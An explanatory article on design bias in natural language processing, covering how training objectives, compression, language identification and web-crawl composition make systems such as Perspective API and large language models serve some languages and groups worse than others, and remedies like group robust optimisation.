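# Design bias in natural language processing: how modelling choices help some groups of users more than others

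## What design bias is

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. An NLP system has design bias when choices made in building or testing it cause it to work better for some groups of people than for others. A group can be the speakers of a language or dialect, only its native speakers, or people who share a trait such as age or gender. The bias can be unintentional, and developers often do not know about it.

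*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates design bias with a scenario in which Carl, from the United States, and Aditya, from India, both want to use Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for rudeness and abuse. It works better for Carl, partly because it misses "presstitute", a blend of "press" and "prostitute" that people use to insult journalists they consider bought. The word became popular on social media after an Indian government minister began using it on Twitter in 2015.

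Carl and Aditya are fictional, but gaps of this kind are real. Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, identified errors that toxicity models make on text from outside the West. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, cite two scores from that study. On Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, an abusive Hindi word got 0.10 and the same insult in English got 0.97. A filter with a cut-off of 0.7, which some researchers have used, would catch the English insult and miss the Hindi one. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, retrained the model without publishing version numbers, so later scores may differ. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day of operation.

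Outsiders can measure Perspective's disparities but cannot determine their cause. Santy and colleagues plausibly suggest that a researcher born in the United States who sets out to build a toxicity filter will probably start with American English sentences and ask people to label those. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training examples, how they did it or where the text came from, so nobody outside Jigsaw can check whether this happened with Perspective.

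### The definition

Santy and colleagues say design bias occurs when a researcher or practitioner makes choices that cause models and datasets to "systematically work better for some populations over others". Dataset choices include where the text comes from, what language it is in, and who is asked to label it. Model choices include the training data, how developers clean it, and the objective function, which is the quantity that training is meant to improve. They trace many of these choices to positionality, the views a person holds because of identity and experience. They also apply the term to datasets and models, and their study measured whose judgements the datasets and models match best.

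*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) gives a later, shorter definition, in which design biases arise when researchers make choices that improve a model's performance for specific sub-populations. Its main example is the excess of English in training text, which raises performance in English more than in other languages. Santy and colleagues also name the emphasis on English as a prominent case, but they mean the emphasis across the whole field, not just in training text. The shorter definition also leaves out positionality, which is probably wise, because a developer from any country who downloads the public web will end up with a great deal of English.

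The 2023 definition includes the word "systematically", so one wrong answer to one user in Lagos is just an error. A performance gap, meaning a difference between a system's scores for two groups on comparable material, points to design bias if it holds across many users and someone can trace it to a design choice. Users notice when a system fails outright, but Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021) observe in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* that output which is merely worse for some people does not look worse to any one of them, and the difference becomes evident only in comparison.

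### Stereotypes and unequal service

Much of the research on bias in NLP concerns the prejudices that a model picks up from text. Santy and colleagues call these social biases and use two examples to distinguish them from design biases. The association "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" is a social bias, which a model learns because people's writing contains it. A captioning system that fails to recognise women's voices has a design bias. The social bias misrepresents women regardless of who uses the system, whereas the design bias makes the system work less well for the women who use it.

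The captioning example comes from *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017), which used videos of speakers stating their own language background and found lower accuracy for women and for speakers from Scotland. The gender result has not held up well. A follow-up, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017), found that YouTube's error rates differed by dialect and race, with the lowest rates for General American and for white speakers, but did not differ reliably by gender. Newer speech models have often transcribed women more accurately than men, with exceptions by dialect, so the example is useful for explaining design bias but is a poor guide to current systems.

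The distinction is also hard to draw in practice. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because the sentence names an identity. The filter had presumably learned a social association from comments in which "gay" appeared mostly in attacks, but the effect is unequal service, because it flags harmless comments by gay users.

Santy and colleagues support their distinction between social and design biases with an older one. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) divided bias in computer systems into three kinds: pre-existing bias, which comes from social institutions and practices; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which arises in the context of use. Santy and colleagues class social biases as pre-existing and design biases as emergent, and they explain "emergent" as originating in the computing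 system itself.

That explanation does not fit the 1996 scheme, where emergent bias depends on who uses a system and in what setting. Perspective's problems fall under all three of the scheme's headings. If its builders started from American English because American research usually does, the bias was pre-existing. The bias is also technical, because Perspective scores each short text in isolation and so gives a slur that a community has reclaimed the same score among friends as in an attack. Emergent bias appears when a filter that worked tolerably on American comments is installed on an Indian news site. Classing design bias as emergent is therefore too narrow, though Santy and colleagues' definition does not depend on that classification.

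### Where design bias can enter

Hovy and Prabhumoye list five points where bias gets into a system: the data, the annotation, the input representation, the model and the research design.

Training data can introduce design bias. Developers trained many grammar tools on newswire from the 1980s and 1990s, written by a small and similar group of people (typically white, middle-aged, educated men). The tools then identified nouns and verbs less accurately in text by people under 35 and by ethnic minorities. Those tools are now outdated, but Reusens and colleagues found that more recent chat models also perform differently for different groups of English speakers, at least on classification tasks. Annotation adds bias when annotators don't share the writers' norms and mistake harmless banter for hate speech.

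The input representation is how words are encoded for a system. Hovy and Prabhumoye discuss word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, in which "man" was to "programmer" as "woman" was to "homemaker". The model can then make a skew worse, because training rewards correct predictions even when they rest on an accidental pattern in the data. Models also tend to give an answer when the input doesn't contain enough information for one. For example, the Turkish pronoun "o" does not mark gender, but when translating it in a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, a system may make the doctor a man and the nurse a woman. It should instead indicate that the gender is unclear.

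Under research design, Hovy and Prabhumoye mostly discuss which languages and topics researchers study. A random sample of tweets from 2013 contained 31 languages. About two-thirds of these languages had no treebank, a collection of grammatically analysed sentences used to train a parser, though many had millions of speakers. The Universal Dependencies project has since addressed that shortage, but the cause is general. Researchers choose languages that already have data, and their work produces more data in those languages. The choice of languages also shapes the methods researchers use. Early language models predicted a word from the few words before it, which suits English, and Hovy and Prabhumoye doubt that the field would have relied on such models so heavily if it had started with Finnish.

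Research design in this sense is narrower than design bias, which can enter at all five points. Choosing newswire, hiring annotators from one country and keeping a model that never declines to answer are all design choices. Hovy and Prabhumoye come close to the wider idea in their advice on countermeasures, which covers datasets, labelling, representation, algorithms and evaluation. That advice uses the phrase "design bias" two years before Santy and colleagues defined it. All this is hard to reconcile with the popular claim that bias lies only in the data.

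### What counts as harm

Neither definition of design bias gives a reason to object to it, because a difference in how well a system works for different groups is not in itself grounds for complaint. A model for African languages, for example, works better for speakers of those languages. Santy and colleagues welcome such specialised systems and deny that every language technology has to work for everyone.

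In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on "bias" in NLP systems and sorted them by motivation and proposed technique. In 23 papers the motivation was vague or absent. About a third of the papers showed no apparent ethical concern, and often treated bias only as something that lowers performance. Even papers with a clear motivation often failed to explain which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, and to whom.

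Blodgett and colleagues used a standard distinction between allocational and representational harms. Allocational harms arise when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harms arise when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to recognise that it exists. Thirty papers gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Nearly all the papers looked for the source of bias in a system's predictions, and many also looked in datasets. Very few examined decisions such as how to define the task, what to tell annotators or which metric to use.

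The survey covers work from before May 2020, so its counts leave out later research. Hartmann and colleagues still make the same complaint in 2026 about the use of Perspective in building and grading language models, where one company's unexamined idea of toxicity came to be treated as a neutral measurement.

Design bias harms a group through worse service, higher cost or wrong treatment. Aditya gets worse service because the filter lets through insults that Carl's filter would have caught. People whose language takes more computation to process pay more when the provider charges by the amount of text, measured in the system's own units. Speakers of African American English are treated wrongly when a filter flags their harmless posts, which Perspective does disproportionately often. These categories do not correspond to those of the older division, because flagging a post may both silence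 its writer and insult the writer's dialect.

### How developers build a language model

Most of these systems are now large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build one in roughly five steps.

Developers first collect text, mostly from copies of the public web, and add books, computer code and other material. They then remove duplicates, spam and often text that a classifier marks as toxic. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective for this, according to Hartmann and colleagues, so its errors can affect people who never post comments. A language's share is the fraction of the remaining text that is in that language. High-resource languages have a lot of usable digital text and low-resource languages have little, however many people speak them.

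Before a model processes text, a fixed procedure called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Developers usually build the tokenizer from a sample of text, giving the most frequent strings their own tokens. As a result, a common English word is often one token, while an equally common word in a low-resource language may take several. The tokenizer is hard to change later because the model learns everything in terms of its tokens.

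Pretraining comes next, and is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that actually follows, the penalty is $-\log p$. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. The training program adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Hovy and Prabhumoye note that predicting the next word in this way reproduces the world as people have written about it, regardless of how anyone would like it to be.

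A pretrained model continues text but does not answer requests reliably until developers tune it. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on example requests with good answers. In preference tuning, people or other models judge which of two or more answers is better. Developers often train a separate reward model on these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. They also train many recent models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems.

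Developers test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. They do this throughout development, not only at the end, and keep the versions that score higher. If a group's language or dialect appears in no benchmark, how well the model works for that group doesn't affect which version they keep.

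## How a better average can leave a group worse off

Before developers collect any text, they choose what training should optimise, and they nearly always choose an average. In pretraining it is the average penalty over all tokens, which researchers call the average loss. Every token counts equally, so a group counts in proportion to how much of the text comes from it. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's adjustable numbers, $\alpha_k$ for group $k$'s share of the training data and $L_k(\theta)$ for the model's average loss on that group's data. Training then minimises

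$$L(\theta) = \sum_k \alpha_k L_k(\theta).$$

Each group's share of users matters because a model has limited capacity, and what helps with one group's text may not help with another's. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a model that has only one adjustable number. Suppose 90% of users want the number to be −1, the other 10% want it to be 1, and each user's loss is the distance between the model's number and the one they want. At 0, everyone has a loss of 1. Moving to −1 cuts the majority's loss to 0 but doubles the minority's to 2, and the average falls from 1 to 0.2. This is the lowest possible average, so minimising the average gives the majority the number it wants. A separate number for each group would remove the conflict. Language models have billions of adjustable numbers but also a vast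 amount to learn, so some of the conflict remains.

The same thing can happen when developers compare two versions of a system. In an invented example, one group makes up 90% of users and scores 80, while the other makes up 10% and scores 70, so the average is 79. A change to the model moves the scores to 84 and 64. The average rises to 82, but the gap between the groups doubles from 10 points to 20. The large group's four-point gain adds 3.6 to the average and the small group's six-point loss subtracts only 0.6, so the average would still have risen if the small group had lost almost 36 points.

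A developer who looks only at the average will keep this change. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) compared 13 model variants on 11 multilingual datasets and found that better overall performance did not necessarily mean more equal performance across languages.

The groups' shares can also change over time. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a service whose developers keep retraining it on data from current users. People who get poor results leave, their group's share shrinks, and the next model serves them worse. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, random fluctuations were enough to start this cycle, and in most runs one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds of retraining. The cycle depends on users being able to switch to another service, which speakers of a low-resource language often can't do.

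### Whether the data or the model is to blame

In June 2020, people on Twitter shared the output of a tool that sharpens blurry photographs. It had turned a blurry but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, quotes the reply of Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." LeCun added that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

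That prediction is plausible and fits the formula above, since swapping two groups' shares would swap who loses. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, nevertheless rejects the belief that a model "merely reflects" the bias in its data. Developers who train on the same data can make different design choices, which affect who bears the errors. Hooker's examples include how long to train and whether to use differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. There is also a practical argument for looking beyond the data, since correcting it by resampling or reweighting requires developers to know in advance which traits matter, and to have complete labels for those traits and for anything that could stand in for them.

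Stinson describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, so there was no error in the data to correct.

This dispute is partly about words, because unequal shares do harm only when someone adopts a rule that weights people by share, and such a rule does little harm when the shares are equal. But researchers can test the strict claim that a model only reflects its data by keeping the training data fixed, changing the model, and checking whether the errors move from one group to another.

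### Compressing a model without changing its training data

Compression comes close to being that experiment. Developers compress a trained model so that it needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. In pruning, they remove weights (the model's adjustable numbers), typically those closest to zero. In quantization, they keep the weights but store each one less precisely. The simplest method for $N$ bits divides every weight by a step size

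$$\Delta = \frac{\max |W|}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

and rounds to the nearest whole number, where $\max|W|$ is the size of the largest weight. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.7, the step is 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and one of 0.04 disappears.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the model's weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the false positive rate (the share of people without blond hair whom the model labelled blond) rose in relative terms by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women.

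Those percentages make the contrast look larger than it was. The men's rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, and the women's from 4.12% to about 4.4%. The model also missed more blond women, and the total error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The difference by age is more convincing: errors rose by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones, and among men, by 49% for the older group and 8% for the younger. Quantization to 8 bits had a much smaller effect, changing the usual prediction for about 400 photographs, compared with 5,057 after the heavy pruning.

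Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer an explanation. They define a group's excess loss $R(a)$ as its loss after pruning minus its loss before, and prove that, leaving out a small remainder,

$$R(a) \le \|g_a\|\,\|\bar\theta-\theta^*\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_a\,\|\bar\theta-\theta^*\|^2.$$

Pruning moves the weights by a distance $\|\bar\theta-\theta^*\|$, which is the same for every group. The gradient $g_a$ measures how quickly the group's loss changes when the weights move slightly. The curvature $\lambda_a$ tends to be large when many of the group's examples lie close to the model's decision boundary.

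Small groups tend to have large gradients because training minimises the average loss. Training settles where no small change to the weights lowers that average, so the groups' gradients, each multiplied by the group's share, must cancel out. If the shares are 90% and 10%, the small group's gradient is nine times as long as the large group's. Small changes to the weights could still help the small group a lot, but they would hurt the large group enough to raise the average. When pruning changes the weights, the small group's loss can therefore rise more than the large group's.

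The formula sets only an upper limit, so it cannot show that a particular group will be worse off. But the results of Tran and colleagues' test on photographs of faces were consistent with it. As they pruned more weights, accuracy for the largest group, with 42% of the data, held steady or rose. The smallest group, with 7%, started with lower accuracy and lost much more.

### Compressed language models

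Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, tested four models with 8 to 103 billion weights. The models are now old, but the study is still unusual in using human judges as well as automatic tests. On the automatic tests, a coarse 4-bit version of the largest model lost 0.7% of its score in languages that use the Latin script and 1.9% in the others. Losses were larger in mathematics, where a 4-bit version of a 35-billion-weight model lost 2.2% in English and an average of 13.1% in other languages. One 8-bit version, however, scored slightly better than the original.

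Fluent speakers then compared answers from the 103-billion-weight model with those from a 4-bit version on 150 demanding prompts. In French, the drop was 0.3% on the automatic tests and 16.6% in the human raters' preferences. In Japanese, it was 1.7% and 16.0%. The two scales differ, however, because the human figure measures how far the compressed model fell short of winning half the comparisons. A drop of 16.6% means it won about 42% of them.

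The raters noticed damage that the tests missed, but their judgements do not show that it fell mainly on languages with non-Latin scripts. The drop was 4.6% in both Korean and Spanish and 7.4% in English. Excluding English, the average drops for Latin-script and non-Latin-script languages were almost the same. On an easier set of prompts, English had the largest drop.

Later work has found bigger differences between languages at more extreme compression. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) tested a 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B on translation from English. The model's score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, fell by about 2 points in French and Japanese and 17 in Bengali and Malayalam. Languages that started with low scores lost the most. Since Japanese lost so little, the amount of training text probably matters more here than the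 script.

Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, quantized two small models to 3 bits and measured their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). For Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity rose to 1.35 times its original value in English, 3.04 times in Japanese and 4.37 times in Arabic.

On a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 41.8% in English, from 52.1% to 30.7% in Japanese and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean, a loss of 21 to 23 points in each language. The losses differ more when measured against the 25% that guessing among four options would give. The model lost about 58% of its above-chance accuracy in English, 79% in Japanese and 88% in Korean, which leaves Korean-speaking users with a model that does little better than guessing.

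Someone could still blame the data, because many quantization methods use a short calibration text to determine which rounding errors matter. GPTQ, a common method, rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error measured on that text. Thomas followed the usual practice and calibrated on English only, so although the training data stayed fixed, the much smaller calibration dataset had its own bias.

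*Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) varied only the language of the calibration text to measure its effect. Multilingual text usually gave better perplexity than English, by up to 3.52 points on average across ten languages. With another quantization method, AWQ, perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 14.88 to 14.64. Gains on tasks were small. A mixture of languages raised accuracy on the knowledge test from 48.9% to 50.5%, a gain close to the margin of error, and calibrating in Swahili alone lowered it to 44.3%.

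For larger models, the calibration language may hardly matter. In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) shrank Llama 3.3 70B to as little as a sixth of its size, using calibration text in English, Norwegian or Malayalam. They found no significant differences between the calibration languages on English or Norwegian questions. The title is broader than this finding, because comparing calibration languages does not establish that compression harms Norwegian and English users equally. The study also used no human raters, and its multiple-choice set-up forced every version to give a valid option, which may have raised the weaker versions' scores.

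Results on pruned language models are similar. *M-Wanda* (2025) found that removing half the weights is enough to substantially harm multilingual performance. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) examines removing some of the sub-networks, or experts, that make up a model. With moderate pruning, English calibration text worked about as well as other text across seven languages, but using the wrong language did more damage as fewer experts remained. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pruned models could often pick the right answer from a list but could not produce it. Calibrating on a balanced mixture of nine languages raised scores on both tasks, but a gap of about 44 points remained between them. A developer who tests a pruned model only with multiple-choice questions will therefore overestimate it in any language.

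Compression can also affect languages differently in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compared five quantization methods. On questions that test for social bias and on harmful instructions, the models' behaviour changed less in English than in other languages. On a test that measures preference for stereotyped sentences, their behaviour varied more in English than in French.

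These experiments refute the strict claim that a model only reflects its data. But LeCun was partly right, since the groups that lose most are often those with little training text. A developer compressing a model can't change how much text it was trained on for each group, but can compress to 4 bits instead of 2, or pay for a larger model, and these choices affect how much the smaller groups lose.

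### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also replace the average itself. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta).$$

In the invented example, worst-group performance falls from 70 to 64, so a developer who used this criterion would reject the change.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical way to train like this. The program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. Each training example changes the model in proportion to its group's current weight, so groups on which the model does badly have more influence on training. The method added less than 5% to the running time.

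At first it barely worked. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce, and the failures appeared only on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent the perfect fit, either by stopping training early or by penalising large weights. With that change, the accuracy figures were as follows:

| Task | Worst group, average loss | Worst group, group DRO | Everyone, average loss | Everyone, group DRO |
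|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| Blond hair in photographs | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbird or landbird | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |

The worst group gained 11 to 41 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 4. Simply giving small groups more weight was less reliable. On the sentence task, it left the worst group at 64.8%, lower than with ordinary training. Developers use a similar kind of reweighting when they add extra text in small languages.

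The groups in the sentence task were kinds of sentence, not kinds of people. Words such as "never" are common in contradictory pairs, so a model can learn to treat them as a sign of contradiction and then misjudge pairs that contain them but don't contradict. The experiment used BERT, a language model that is long out of date. It shows that the method can correct a misleading shortcut, but not that it gives speakers of a dialect a better chatbot.

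Hashimoto and colleagues had tested something closer to that a year earlier, with an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African American English and in standard American English. They did not tell the program which tweets belonged to which group. Instead they chose a threshold $\eta$ and minimised the average of

$$\big[\max(0,\; \ell-\eta)\big]^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. Examples with a loss below the threshold count for nothing, and squaring makes the worst ones count most. If a group is badly served, many of its examples will be above the threshold, whoever its members are. With a suitable threshold this puts a ceiling on the loss of every group above a chosen minimum size.

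In the experiment, 1,000 paid participants retyped tweets with the system's help. Among those retyping African American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system rose from 0.70 to 0.85. The other group's ratings fell slightly. These figures are estimates from a simulation, based on the participants' answers, of how the user base would develop. The participants did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing, so the result is stronger evidence about the text than about the community.

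Few results exist for more recent systems. *CTC-DRO* (2025) adapted worst-group training to multilingual speech recognition. In its larger tests, it cut the character error rate for the worst-served language by about 9% when every language had the same amount of data, and by 23.7% for one model when the amounts were unequal. *RobustDebias* (2026) applies the idea to language models but groups sentences by whether they mention topics such as gender or religion. That grouping addresses how a model writes about people but does not show which users the model serves badly.

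The main practical difficulty with group DRO is that it requires a group label for every training example. Languages are easy to label, because software can usually identify the language of a text. Dialect, age and native language are much harder, and a group that nobody thought to label gets no protection. Hashimoto and colleagues' version needs no labels, but it can't distinguish a minority's writing from spam, typing errors and deliberate sabotage, which also produce high losses. The researchers advise against using it for decisions about loans or criminal justice, since the examples it picks out may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

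### The objection from levelling down

Critics of equality as a goal often point out that one can reach it by making the better-off worse off. The same objection applies to a developer who minimises the gap between groups. Such a developer would prefer scores of 60 and 60 to scores of 84 and 64, even though both groups do worse. Tran and colleagues' measure of unfairness also has this problem. It is the largest difference between groups in the loss that pruning adds, so pruning that damaged every group severely but equally would count as perfectly fair.

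Worst-group training is less vulnerable to this problem. A developer who follows it would never choose scores of 60 and 60 over 84 and 64, because the worst score would fall. But they would choose 66 and 66 over 84 and 64, which takes 18 points from nine-tenths of the users to give 2 points to the rest. The formula also ranks 66 and 66 equal to 84 and 66, although the second is plainly better. Using the average to break ties easily fixes this, but the criterion still allows any loss to other users for a small gain to the worst-off. In the experiments the losses were mostly modest, though Sagawa and colleagues found that when they favoured small groups too strongly, those groups improved but larger ones did worse.

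Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their approach inherits this problem from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society does the best it can for its worst-off members. They mention an alternative from the economist John Harsanyi, who kept the average but discounted gains more heavily the better off a person already is. That is a reasonable compromise, though a mild discount changes little. If a developer averages the square roots of the scores in the invented example, the move from 80 and 70 to 84 and 64 still counts as an improvement. The discount has to be much steeper before the small group's six-point loss outweighs the large group's four-point gain.

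## Collecting and filtering the training text

A model can learn only from the text it is trained on. Most of that text comes from a crawl, a collection of public web pages that a program copies by following links. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive to which a non-profit of the same name regularly adds new snapshots of the web. They identify the language of each page, discard pages they consider unusable, and decide how much to keep in each language.

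These steps set the shares $\alpha_k$ in the average loss. If a filter keeps a fraction $r_k$ of group $k$'s text, the group's share becomes

$$\alpha'_k = \frac{\alpha_k r_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j r_j}.$$

A filter changes each group's share of the training text only if it keeps a larger fraction of some groups' text than others'. These differences compound when several filters favour the same group. Suppose three filters each keep 90% of one group's text and 70% of another's. If the filters act independently, 73% of the first group's text remains, compared with 34% of the second's.

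### How much of the web is in English

Estimates of how much of the web is in English range from about a fifth to about a half. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, sampled 100,000 documents from Common Crawl and identified 43.0% as English. W3Techs, a company that surveys websites, puts English at 49.5% of sites in August (*Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 2026). OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts it at 20.1% of pages (*WWW State of Multilingualism*, 2026).

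| Source | Unit | English | Chinese | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takase and Honda, sample of Common Crawl | Documents | 43.0% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| W3Techs | Websites | 49.5% | 1.3% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| OBDILCI, whole web | Pages | 20.1% | 19.0% | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| OBDILCI, most visited sites | Pages | 21.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 6.9% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how languages are counted. W3Techs appears to give each website a single language, since its listed shares add up to almost exactly 100%, which would not happen if a site in three languages counted three times. OBDILCI's *MAIN Project* shows how this can inflate English's share, using an imaginary web of five sites and 62 pages. English accounts for 25 of the pages, so its true share is 40%. One site is entirely in English, two mix English with other languages, and two have no English. If a surveyor records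 only the language of each home page, and every site that has English opens in English, English gets three of the five sites, or 60%.

OBDILCI proposes correcting W3Techs' English figure by dividing it by the average number of languages per site. In the example, that average is 1.6, which reduces 60% to 37.5%. The average for the real web is uncertain. OBDILCI has put it at about 2 for the popular sites that W3Techs samples, but the April 2026 table gives 3, so the corrected share could be 25% or 16.5%. OBDILCI also has an interest in defending its own competing method.

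The figures for Chinese differ even more, dropping from 19.0% to 2.8%. OBDILCI explains that lists of the most visited sites lean towards European languages, which would explain some of the drop. Whatever the true figure is, a developer who starts from Common Crawl can use only what the crawl contains, so about 43% English is the right baseline for judging training data.

The English in a crawl also comes disproportionately from a few countries. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, an English collection that Google researchers filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages they sampled. Servers in India hosted 3.4% as many pages as American servers, and servers in Nigeria 0.03% as many, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is a poor guide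 to the writer's, since a newspaper in Lagos can rent space on a server in Virginia, but foreign hosting would have to be very common to explain a gap this large.

### How much English reaches the models

Most developers do not publish which languages they train on, so Takase and Honda estimated them from text the models generated. They gave each model only the marker that opens a text and had it generate 1,000 tokens, drawing each at random according to the model's probabilities. They did this 100,000 times per model and ran a language identifier on the results. They assumed that a model trained to predict text will produce languages in roughly the proportions of its training text.

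Meta published the mix for Llama 2, which made a check possible. Takase and Honda ranked the languages in the published mix and in the generated text, and compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation. Leaving ties aside, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of languages that come in the same order in both rankings and $D$ the number that come in opposite orders. The result was 0.77 for the version with 7 billion weights and 0.80 for the one with 13 billion. A value of 0.80 means that the rankings agree on nine pairs out of ten. Runs of the larger model with two different random seeds gave 0.70 and 0.71, and three models with public training text gave between 0.61 and 0.71.

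This check supports the order of the languages better than the percentages. Two rankings can agree perfectly when one mix is 60% English and the other 95%. Program code may also push the English figure up, because the identifier has to assign code to some human language. The gap between the crawl and the models is too large for such errors to explain easily:

| Source of text | English | Chinese | Russian | Japanese |
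|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japanese developers) | 63.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 36.4% |

The estimates come from small versions of models that are one or two generations old, but they still give an idea of how strong the selection was. If all of Llama 3.1's text had come from a crawl like the one in the first row, an English document would have to have been about 16 times as likely as a non-English one to reach the model. For Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the figure is about 4. Russian, the second most common language in the crawl, is nearly absent from the text of all these models.

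Developers exclude some text deliberately. The makers of C4, for example, wanted an English collection and discarded text in other languages. Takase and Honda add that Japanese scores on translated mathematics problems and similar tests rose with total training, not just with training in Japanese, so developers who judge models on such tests have little incentive to include other languages.

Few developers disclose the mix of languages in their training text, and disclosure has not become more common with time. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) reviewed the official documents for 41 models or model groups with public weights. Only two met the study's standard for disclosing language composition. Llama 2 met it, but its successor, Llama 3.1, did not, despite a higher overall disclosure score. None of the 14 that came with open training data, or enough information to rebuild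 it, met the standard, though outsiders can at least measure the languages in open data themselves.

*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of English and French models, does give the shares of its training text. The developers varied the mix over 4 trillion tokens of training, with English at 54% to 65%, French at 24% to 39% and code at 8% to 14%. Even this project, designed for French speakers, used more English than French.

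European law does not require developers to report each language's share of their training data either. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union must publish a summary of this data on a form that accompanies the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). On the form, they describe which languages the data covers, with particular attention to the EU's official languages, but a model trained on 40% English text and one trained on 95% could have identical entries.

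### Identifying the language of a page

Developers cannot read billions of pages, so they use a language identifier, usually a small, fast classifier that works from short runs of letters or words. If it fails to recognise a language, pages in that language disappear or end up under another label. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, tested eight identifiers on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, with labels from volunteers who speak them. They scored each language by

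$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the fraction of lines labelled as a language that are really in it, and the recall $R$ is the fraction of the language's lines that the identifier finds.

GlotLID, the identifier with the widest coverage, scored 96.5 out of 100 on a standard test of professionally translated sentences. On web text it scored 68.6, counting only the languages it is meant to handle. Some of the drop may be because the two tests cover different sets of languages. But Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to use existing identifiers, including GlotLID, to find pages for the volunteers to label. Pages that no identifier recognises could not get into the test, so accuracy on web text may be lower than the test shows.

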